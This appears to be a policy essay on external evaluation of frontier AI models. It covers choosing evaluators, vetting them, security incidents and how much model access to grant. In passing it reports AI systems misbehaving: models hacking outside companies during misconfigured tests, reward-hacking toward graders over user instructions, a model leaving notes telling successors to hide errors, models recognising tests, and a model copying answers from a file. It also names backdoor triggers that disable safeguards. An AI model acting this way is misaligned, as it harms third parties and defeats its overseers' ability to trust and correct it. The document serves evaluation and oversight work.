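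| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Of the 15 people who did best across 12 questions about the trial, 10 were superforecasters, 5 were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. The differences between the forecasting groups were not statistically significant, and the actual success rates come from roughly five successful novices in one trial group and four in the other. But the virologists, who had the deepest laboratory knowledge, clearly did not have an advantage in predicting what beginners could do. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

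Superforecasters have done worse at predicting the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that both experts and superforecasters expected AI models to take until 2030 to reach certain abilities that would increase the risk of an epidemic, but that models reached some of them within months of the survey, including matching a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

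Superforecasters expected relatively little from AI in all three cases. This made their forecasts better for the laboratory trial, where AI turned out not to help, and worse where AI advanced quickly. Their good result in the trial may therefore partly reflect a general habit of expecting little change. A developer that wants to discover new dangers should be careful with evaluators who have this habit, even if their records are good.

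### How much better selection can help

Research on hiring has the largest samples but is furthest from AI testing. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens, 2022) combined earlier analyses covering many occupations. It estimated a validity, or correlation with job performance, of 0.07 for years of job experience, 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers against a fixed guide.

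Sackett and colleagues' estimates for work samples and interviews are lower than the ones psychologists had used for decades. A widely used 1998 review had put work samples at 0.54 and structured interviews at 0.51. Researchers often test a selection method only on people who already have the job. These people are more alike than the applicants were, which makes the method look weaker than it is, so analysts adjust the estimate upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analysts had often adjusted it too much.

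Suppose a developer chooses the top tenth of a large pool of candidates using a predictor whose correlation with performance is r. If the predictor follows a normal distribution, the chosen candidates' average score on it is about 1.75 standard deviations above the pool's mean. (The height of the normal curve at the 90th percentile is 0.1755, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 1.755.) If performance rises in a straight line with the predictor, their expected performance is about 1.75r standard deviations above the pool's mean.

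| Method of selection | Validity r | Expected gain in standard deviations | Chance that a chosen candidate performs below the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing names from a hat | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% |

Suppose candidates would find an average of 10 of the 20 flaws in a model, with a standard deviation of 3. Evaluators chosen by experience would then find about 0.4 more flaws on average than the candidates as a whole, those chosen by a work sample 1.7 more, and those chosen by a structured interview 2.2 more. These gains are worth having, but more than a fifth of the evaluators chosen by structured interview would still find fewer flaws than the average candidate.

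The table is probably too optimistic for a new kind of evaluation, for several reasons.

Developers rarely have many candidates to choose from. The best of ten is on average only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five 1.16. With five candidates, the expected gain from a work sample falls from 0.58 to 0.38.

The validities measure how well a predictor forecasts job performance over months or years, usually as supervisors rate it, and Sackett and colleagues' figures include a correction for errors in those ratings. Performance on a single evaluation depends much more on luck. If it correlates at 0.5 with an evaluator's lasting skill, and the work sample predicts it only through that skill, the validity drops from 0.33 to about 0.17 and the gain for the top tenth falls to 0.29.

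A work sample predicts performance well because it resembles the job. If the job is new, the person who designs the sample has to guess what the job will involve. Validity also varies between workplaces, even for familiar jobs. Sackett and colleagues' estimates imply that the validity of structured interviews is between 0.18 and 0.66 in about 80% of settings.

The low figure for experience covers only years in a job, not the whole competency record. A record of specific past findings contains more information, and evaluators who have designed sound experiments in one field may well do so in another. Nobody has measured how well such a record predicts performance in AI evaluation. For now it makes sense to use the record to draw up a shortlist, then test the people on it to choose among them.

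### Designing a work sample

A good exercise for AI evaluators gives them a small evaluation with flaws that the organiser has planted. The organiser can invent a model and write a short report on it, complete with raw outputs, a scoring script and conclusions. The candidate has four paid hours to find out what is wrong. The material needs no dangerous biology or real hacking methods, because many of the mistakes that ruin evaluations are the same in every field. The planted flaws might include these:

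- The script counts every refusal as a lack of ability.
- Half of the results come from an earlier checkpoint than the one in the report's title.
- A software tool crashed in a third of the runs, and nobody repeated them.
- The model found a file with the answers and copied them, but the report counts this as success.
- The report claims a failure rate below 1% after 60 runs without a failure, although 60 runs support a bound of only about 5%.

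Some parts of the report should be sound, so that a candidate who objects to everything loses marks for false alarms. At least one part should be unfamiliar to everyone, and could be based on an invented piece of agent software with a two-page manual. A candidate who finds the familiar flaws but misses those in the unfamiliar part may have learned a checklist without understanding why it works.

The organiser writes the marking key before anyone takes the test and gives every candidate identical instructions. Two people then mark each answer separately without knowing who wrote it. The markers should know the material well, because METR's contractors agreed poorly when they marked unfamiliar code. An AI judge could help with a first pass, but someone should compare a sample of its verdicts with the markers'. Candidates can earn credit for a real flaw that the organiser did not plant.

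Short tests are imprecise. Suppose one candidate finds 70% of the flaws in such tests on average and a second candidate finds 50%. On a test with 10 flaws, the weaker candidate would score at least as well as the stronger one about 24% of the time. With 40 flaws, this would happen about 4% of the time, but the test would take days. A developer using a short test should therefore treat scores of 6 and 7 out of 10 as equal and use the result mainly to rule out people who find very little.

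A structured interview can cover what the exercise leaves out. The interviewer might describe an ability that no model has yet and ask each candidate how they would test for it, what result would change their mind and how the test could mislead them. The interviewer scores the answers against a guide written in advance. Designing a test and finding mistakes in someone else's are different skills, and the biology evaluation needs people with both.

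The same kind of exercise can serve as a proficiency test for working evaluators. Planting the flaw in a model instead of a report, as Marks and colleagues did, takes more work but is closer to the actual task, because the evaluator has to decide where to look.

### Two teams and a record of what each missed

Even a carefully selected team is likely to miss things, so a developer can give the same question to two teams that don't discuss their results until both have submitted them. Both teams should have the same access, time and instructions. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the people or from their working conditions.

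The overlap between two teams' findings helps to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If team A finds a flaws, team B finds b, and m of those flaws were found by both, the estimated total is a × b / m. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 6 are found by both. Together they have found 16 different flaws, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so about 4 flaws remain unfound.

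The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. This is likely, so the developer should read the result as "at least 4". If the two teams' findings barely overlap, many flaws may remain, and a third team or more time would be worthwhile.

The organiser should then record what each team missed. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports state the evaluators' expertise, experience and credentials. An internal log could add the question, the checkpoint, the instructions, the hours worked, the flaws the team found and the flaws that the other team, users or an incident later revealed. It should also give the apparent reason for each miss, since having no time to test a tool is different from testing it and overlooking the problem.

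The log also needs to include clean results. If it lists only problems, a team that reported nothing wrong with a model that later proved sound gets no credit, and evaluators might start reporting doubtful problems to protect their standing.

### Objections to testing evaluators

Testing candidates takes time from scarce people, and the best candidates may refuse to sit an exam. A rough calculation suggests that money is not a serious obstacle. Four hours for each of ten candidates would cost $4,000 at $100 an hour, the rate most of the GPT‑4 testers interviewed in 2023 earned. Two markers who each spend an hour on every answer would add $2,000. Two weeks of an engineer's time to build the exercise would cost about $13,500 at the midpoint of METR's advertised research salaries. The total is just under $20,000, and later rounds would be much cheaper. METR already selects its researchers mainly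 through paid work tests, so experienced people evidently accept them.

A second team is a larger expense that can double the cost of an evaluation, and it also occupies people whom another developer needs. The developer could limit the overlap between the teams to the work where a miss would be most serious. For the biology evaluation, two teams might independently judge the same 50 answers and divide the rest.

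A test exercise can leak, because candidates talk to each other and someone may post it online. Candidates may also practise for a familiar style of test. AI competitions have a similar problem. In *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026), where 22 teams built systems to answer questions about short films, the organisers made the final test from films released during the competition. The rankings differed substantially from those on the public test, though the overall winner still came first in both divisions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) also found little agreement between the public and hidden rankings in one of its two tracks. In the other track, the top teams all had the same public score, so the public test could not separate them.

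These contests ranked software that teams had tuned to a public test, so rankings of people might change less, but the remedy is much the same. An organiser can keep a stock of flaws and build each new report from a different selection. They can also put the same type of flaw in a new setting and check whether people who found the old one also find the new one.

Candidates might use AI models to find the planted flaws, and there is little reason to forbid this if they will have AI tools in the real work. In that case, the organiser should first run the exercise on a good model. Any flaws the model finds unaided are too easy, so they won't help distinguish between candidates.

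The most serious objection to testing evaluators with planted flaws is that an organiser can plant only flaws it has thought of, while a developer hires outsiders partly to find what nobody inside has imagined. A team might find every planted flaw and still miss a new kind of danger.

An organiser can give candidates an old model with a fault that was discovered only after experts had tested it, and see who finds the fault. This works only if candidates haven't read about the fault, so a developer's unpublished incidents are the best material. Training a hidden fault into a model also helps, particularly if someone outside the marking team chooses the fault. But neither method proves that an evaluator will notice something new, and a developer that relied on test scores alone could end up with evaluators who all think like the test's author. Choosing a second team for its different background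 can reduce this risk, provided that team also passes the exercise.

After a model is released, users or later evaluators will find flaws in it, and the organiser can check the log to see which of the original evaluators missed them. A single developer is unlikely to collect enough cases this way to calculate a validity. If several developers gave their evaluators the same exercise and pooled the results with the later logs, they might reach the 70 or so people that a first direct study would need.

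## Vetting evaluators for security and misuse risk

A test exercise can show that an evaluator is good at finding flaws, but not whether they will keep secrets or handle a dangerous model responsibly. Evaluators may see information that Anthropic keeps from the public because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

### What developers fear

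A competitor or foreign government might learn how the company trains its models, or obtain a copy of one. A thief might steal an evaluator's login and use the model unnoticed. Someone with permission to retrain a model might tamper with it, for instance by adding a secret phrase that switches off its safeguards. An evaluator who tests a helpful-only model might learn how to make a weapon.

Some of these dangers come from dishonest people and others from honest people in careless organisations, so a developer has to check both.

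In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although the company had restricted the model to selected organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. The contractor may have done routine quality checks rather than safety testing, but the case shows how one person with a valid login can let others in. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a security executive who thought a leak was nearly inevitable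 because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

Carelessness can also harm outsiders. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured a test and gave a Meta model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May, and Willison notes that Irregular was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had an interest in blaming its contractor, but if its account is correct, a background check on Irregular's staff would not have revealed the faulty test setup.

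### The RUSI taskforce report

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a detailed map of these risks in May 2026. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. The report covers private evaluators of closed models and leaves out government ones. It lists seven risks:

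- **Model theft:** copying a model, either by taking its weights or by training an imitation on its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** learning enough about how a company trained a model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** altering the model itself, so that the change affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** getting past the safeguards without altering the model.
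- **Accidental exposure:** releasing sensitive information by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** obtaining an evaluator's login, for example through a fake email.
- **Access persistence:** exploiting access that stayed open after the work ended.

Hurel and colleagues treat "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the risks they assess. They rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

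| What the evaluator can reach | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Safety bypass |
| Its internals, read only | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Its internals, with permission to change them | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
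| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and systems | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Permission to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access, because it lets an attacker alter the model's behaviour directly. Hurel and colleagues consider access to answers and to evaluation results the least risky overall, although in their matrix every kind except access to settings has at least one high rating.

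The framework's ratings are expert judgements, and it describes some of the threats as hypothetical. Few of its examples involve outside evaluators. One that comes close is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023. The full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could no longer control who had it. The framework also focuses on human attackers and human mistakes, so it offers little help with a model that breaks out of a test.

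Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual protections for each risk. Those relevant to vetting include security screening of staff, an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins, and a duty to report breaches. They make either the developer or both the developer and the evaluator responsible for each protection. But they don't say what should disqualify a person, how long screening may take or how someone could contest a refusal.

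Their wider recommendations fall into three groups:

1. Developers, evaluators and policymakers should agree on common names for levels of access and on which level each kind of evaluation needs.
2. They should develop shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, with help from cybersecurity specialists. Evaluators would request only what a test requires.
3. They should share information about incidents, use it to correct the risk ratings and coordinate across borders so that evaluators don't face contradictory rules.

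The first recommendation in RUSI's web summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation.

### Checking the person

A developer can reuse the identity check from the competency record, but must also tie each login to one person and forbid sharing logins.

A security background check covers the employers and references in the competency record, as well as sanctions lists, current clients and, where the law allows, criminal records. It can take from a few days to a few weeks.

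Background checks will usually flag more honest applicants than dangerous ones, because very few applicants intend harm. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 applicants do, and that a check catches half of them but also raises concerns about 2% of the honest applicants. It would flag one dangerous applicant and about 20 honest ones, and the other dangerous applicant would still get in. The developer should therefore talk to flagged applicants before rejecting them, and it still needs to limit what any one evaluator can access.

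**Nationality and export controls.** A government can suddenly bar evaluators from using a model because of their nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order received on 12 June that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

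According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls can apply inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". Export rules normally exempt permanent residents, but Anthropic's description of the order mentions no such exception.

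The government later lifted the controls, and access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The interruption lasted almost three weeks, longer than most known pre-deployment evaluations. A developer can prepare by asking evaluators early about their citizenship, residence status and place of work, and by naming a substitute for anyone an order might exclude. Applying for a licence once testing has begun is unlikely to help, since US rules give the government up to 90 days to decide.

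**Security clearance.** Most private evaluations involve no classified material and need no clearance. Evaluators need one if, for example, a government shares secret intelligence about weapons for a test. Britain's vetting agency has had targets of 25 working days for its standard Security Check and 95 for Developed Vetting, which covers regular work with top-secret material, and it has often missed them. An American top-secret clearance has recently taken around eight months on average. Individuals can't apply without sponsorship from an approved organisation. A developer with three weeks left therefore has to find people who already hold a clearance, most of whom work or have worked for a government or its contractors.

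### Checking the organisation

The developer needs to know where the evaluator will store the model's outputs, who can read them and how soon the evaluator would notice a theft. A security certificate covers part of this. METR, for instance, has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines whether an organisation has suitable security controls on a given date. A Type II audit also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, so a new organisation can't get one quickly.

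A developer vetting evaluators might look for precautions like METR's. In a February post, METR (2026) said that it checks new employees' backgrounds and references, and uses mock questioning to train them to deflect questions about confidential work. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. METR also warns staff not to confirm that it lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it can access.

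A smaller group may not be able to afford all this. Working at the developer's offices reduces the problem, since evaluators can use the company's secured systems. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that on-site evaluators are likely to come across more secrets, sometimes by accident. They suggest supervision, separation from unrelated work, limits on what evaluators take away, personnel vetting and cooling-off periods. With evaluators on site, the developer relies less on their organisation's security and more on the trustworthiness of the individuals.

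### Rules for hazardous findings

The developer and the evaluator should agree on rules for handling dangerous answers before testing starts, so that an evaluator who receives working instructions for a weapon already knows what to do with them. In the biology evaluation, the virologists could score the model's answers on a system that blocks copying and publish only the scores. The contract would specify who may read the answers and when the evaluator must delete them.

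Hurel and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, which they don't specify, and giving good-faith research legal protection. A developer could still keep the findings to itself, so the contract should also name someone outside the company whom the evaluator may inform. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if other mechanisms fail.

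### METR's two security incidents

In August 2026, METR (2026) published an account of two incidents from earlier that year. The incidents are informative because METR already had fairly strong security when they happened.

The March incident began with a researcher who had no access to sensitive data and was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The app, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login requirement and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000.

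The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attacker took nothing else. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often cause heavy use and strange error messages. The developer had also given METR free credits, so it received no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and informed the developer. It now has a formal security review for researchers who want to put an app online, clearer rules against keeping METR credentials on outside devices, and spending alerts where possible.

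In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, scanned new services for weaknesses and sent staff deceptive messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

Around the same time, METR had accidentally made unpublished evaluation data reachable through a website for viewing AI transcripts. The database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. METR took the faulty part of the site offline early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same part of the site in passing, but METR found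 no evidence that they discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and made its credentials expire sooner. Its outside security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the March theft, but the overall account is METR's own. METR made small wording changes to it after several AI companies read a draft.

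Neither incident required a dishonest evaluator. A certificate or a list of controls would not have revealed the researcher's personal server. A developer could learn more by asking the evaluator how it would detect a stolen key. The developer could also agree to send an alert if usage suddenly rises.

### How other inspectors get clearance

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it sends the country each proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality. The country has 30 days to reply and may refuse without giving a reason, in which case the agency proposes someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's board can take up the matter. Countries that have also adopted the Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's inspection rights, have three months to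 object and are considered to have accepted the inspector if they don't.

A country can also withdraw its acceptance later. Iran did so in September 2023, and the IAEA said this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. The agency condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this harder, because a country can object to inspectors in advance but can't have one removed from a team once the country has been notified of an inspection.

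American banks have no such choice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency appoints its own examiners, who have a legal right to examine all of a national bank's affairs. The safeguards are rules that the examiners must follow. With few exceptions, it is a crime for them to accept a loan from a bank they examine, and they may not reveal borrowers' names without permission. A bank that disputes the findings can appeal to the agency's ombudsman. U.S. nuclear power plants must likewise give the regulator's resident inspectors the same access as regular employees, once the inspectors have identified themselves and met the plant's security and safety rules.

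Laws require banks and power plants to admit inspectors. Frontier AI evaluation is more like IAEA inspection because it mostly depends on consent. As long as developers host evaluators voluntarily, they will probably insist on the right to refuse individuals, so the practical task is to limit how they use it.

### When vetting becomes a veto

Security is a convenient reason for refusing a critic, because outsiders rarely see the evidence. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard such a reason is for outsiders to verify. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. An evaluator who could be refused on similar grounds might soften a report to be sure of passing the next security check.

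Developers can also exclude critics without refusing anyone, by never inviting them. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and Mowshowitz considered the assessors credible, though he criticised the limits of the arrangement. But another company could still leave out evaluators it would rather avoid.

Vetting can exclude foreign and independent researchers even if nobody intends it to. Background checks take longer for someone who has lived in several countries, and a freelancer has no security department to fill in a long questionnaire. A developer in a hurry may choose an American employee of a large consultancy because the paperwork is easier.

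The simplest remedy is for a developer to publish its grounds for refusal before it receives any names. These could include a legal prohibition, a proven breach of confidentiality or undisclosed work for a competitor. The list should rule out past criticism. For foreign researchers, the developer should have to name the law that prevents access instead of rejecting a whole nationality as a precaution.

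A developer that refuses an evaluator should also give its reasons in writing within a set time, perhaps five working days. If it doesn't reply by then, the evaluator should count as accepted. Charnock and colleagues already recommend that developers explain to evaluators why they withhold information, and developers could also explain why they refuse people. The evaluator's organisation, not the developer, should choose any replacement, and its report could state how many people the developer refused. Readers would then notice if a company kept turning down experienced evaluators.

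An appeal must be quick to be useful before a launch. One independent person with authority to see confidential evidence could decide within two or three days, while the evaluator works provisionally on less sensitive tasks. The developer's board could appoint this person, though someone from outside the company would be more convincing.

A neutral vetting body would check each evaluator once and give every developer the same answer, without sharing the evaluator's personal file. That would make it harder for one company to blacklist a critic. A government agency has the experience to do this, but it might favour its own country's citizens or come under political pressure. An industry body would be easier to set up but would depend on developers for funding. With either body, one wrong refusal could shut an evaluator out of every developer, so evaluators would need a way to appeal.

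Developers can reasonably point out that they bear the loss if a neutral body clears someone who steals from them. They could keep a right to object to an evaluator based on specific new evidence, but they would have to object before the test begins, as countries do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If evidence of theft or misuse by an evaluator emerges during the test, the developer could suspend that person's access at once and let the rest of the team continue.

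## Choosing the depth of access and setting it up

After a developer has cleared an evaluator, the two sides have to agree which systems the evaluator may use. This should depend on the claim they want to test, because claims about the same model can need very different access. In the biology evaluation, a developer might want an outsider to check any of these:

- The finished product won't help a novice make a pathogen. The evaluator needs the product as customers will get it, with every safeguard on, but with a higher limit on requests.
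- The model lacks the knowledge to help. Safeguards would hide what the model knows, so the evaluator needs a helpful-only model with the filters off.
- A thief who stole the model couldn't teach it what it lacks. The evaluator has to retrain the model, or direct someone who can.
- The company would notice if one of its own AI agents misused biological knowledge. The evaluator needs the monitoring software, its past alerts and conversations with the staff who respond to them.

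A virologist with a helpful-only model could not test the claim about monitoring, however many weeks they had.

If the developer decides what access to give before anyone has decided which claim the evaluation should test, the evaluator may be unable to answer the question people care about. This happened with GPT‑4 in 2023. METR says its predecessor team would have needed to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities.

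Information can sometimes stand in for access to the model. Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the outside reviewers of its retraining experiment on gpt-oss records of its test runs and details of its method, and they reviewed these instead of repeating the experiment. OpenAI changed the method after their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. The reviewers could judge whether the experiment was well designed, but they had to trust OpenAI to report the results accurately.

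### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Information includes details of the training data, the safeguards, the settings in which customers will use the model and the developer's own test results. The paper combines model access and information into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

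Charnock and colleagues also relate these levels to the EU Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Under the Code, a measure can be appropriate because it follows best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, and they match one level to each.

| Level | Model access | Information | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain | Standard in the Code |
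|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | That a dangerous ability or a jailbreak exists, if the evaluator finds one | Whether finding nothing means there is nothing to find | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | More precise estimates of ability, and blind spots in the developer's own tests | What the model could do after retraining | "The state of the art" |
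| AL3 | White-box: full internals, with the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | What a skilled attacker with the weights could get from the model | How staff use the model inside the company, and whether anyone monitors it well | "More innovative" processes |

The matches with the Code are Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The entries on what remains uncertain are partly inferred from their descriptions.

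Charnock and colleagues treat the chain of thought as output, so an evaluator who reads it still has black-box access. By their definition, the organisations that read GPT‑5's reasoning before its release had access no deeper than AL1. If their reading of the Code is right, a developer can meet one of the Code's standards without giving evaluators access to a model's internals.

**Grey-box access** can save an evaluator many runs. A model chooses each word, or part of a word, according to a list of probabilities, which developers usually provide as logarithms (log-probabilities). Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a sentence with the name of a dangerous chemical. An evaluator who can only collect answers has about a 37% chance of never seeing that name in 100 attempts (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An evaluator with the log-probabilities can calculate the 1% from a single query. This works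 only for short, fixed answers, because a laboratory protocol can be phrased in too many ways for anyone to add up all the probabilities. Outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

**White-box access** lets evaluators retrain a model and study its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. They can search the activations for signs that the model recognises a test, even if it never mentions this in its reasoning. In the hidden-goal exercise by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed was the one without this access.

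Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 might suit a step change in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. But choosing a level this way requires a rough idea of how capable the model is, and at that point only the developer has test results. If the developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, it would give outsiders shallow access, which would make them likely to miss the ability too. To avoid this, the developer and evaluator could start at AL1 and agree in advance which results would entitle the evaluator to deeper access, such as a score close to an expert's or signs that the model recognises the test.

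### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also raises the problem of models that recognise tests, and warns that a model could do damage inside the company before its release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

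There is some evidence that misbehaviour can develop during training. Frontier developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards the attempts it scores highly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training continued. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays an OpenAI finding that GPT‑5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator with access to only the final checkpoint might discover such behaviour but could not tell when it began or which part of the training encouraged it.

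Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this case. Its argument is convincing for risks inside the company but matters less for misuse by customers, where the evaluator mostly needs access to the final model and its safeguards.

**Security.** Developers object to deeper access mainly because it gives evaluators more to leak or misuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Even a careful evaluator can lose something valuable, as METR did when its key was stolen.

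A developer can reduce the danger with structured access, in which the evaluator sends commands to the developer's machines and receives the results but never the model's weights. The evaluator could order a retraining run and test the new model without being able to copy it. More advanced methods that would let evaluators analyse a model or its training data without seeing either are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use at this scale. For the most sensitive material, the practical choice is to have the evaluator work at the developer's offices.

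Setting up these protections also takes staff time. Standard procedures and contract templates shorten the negotiations. If one employee coordinates the evaluation, the evaluator doesn't have to contact several departments.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. This is a weak argument for deep access, because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow tests, which take little effort. Their choices don't show whether they would find white-box access worth the trouble.

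### Setting it up

The developer first creates an account for each evaluator that expires automatically and gives access only to what that person's task needs. An evaluator who only queries a model can work remotely with an access key. If the evaluator needs internal code or training records, the developer may prefer to lend out one of its own laptops. When METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, both researchers used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", Reuters reported, and someone accompanied them on site.

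The developer should give the evaluator a fixed name for each checkpoint, the date it was saved and a list of known differences from the planned release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. An evaluator can build and debug tests on an early checkpoint, then run the finished tests on a late one. The developer must not replace a checkpoint with another under the same name, or the evaluator will unknowingly mix results from two models.

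The request limit has to fit the test plan. Developers usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) a customer can use per minute. If an evaluator plans 900 runs of a long task and each run uses 2 million tokens, the total is 1.8 billion. At a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, the runs take at least 30 hours. At 100,000 tokens a minute, they take at least 12.5 days, nearly all of a two-week window. At $10 per million tokens, the runs would cost $18,000, so the two sides need to agree on a computing budget, with a reserve for runs that fail. Retraining needs a separate budget because it uses the developer's scarce AI chips.

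Safeguards come in separate layers, and the developer has to switch each on or off deliberately. Training teaches the model to refuse, while filters check requests and answers from outside the model, so GPT‑5.5 still refused some of SecureBio's requests with the biology filter off. A complete biology test therefore needs three labelled versions: the product as customers will get it, the same model without filters, and a helpful-only model.

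Evaluators also need documentation, including the model's maximum output length, the software tools it trained with, the prompts that work best and the scores the developer measured. Sharing existing documents, as Anthropic did for its 2025 review by METR, is quicker than writing new ones.

Logging protects the developer against theft, but it can also reveal the evaluator's questions. The developer could then train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, which would make that model's scores less meaningful. OpenAI offers some evaluators "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. The developer can still record who connected, when and from where, while the evaluator keeps the full transcripts on a secure system. Evaluators who work on the developer's own laptops have to accept closer monitoring.

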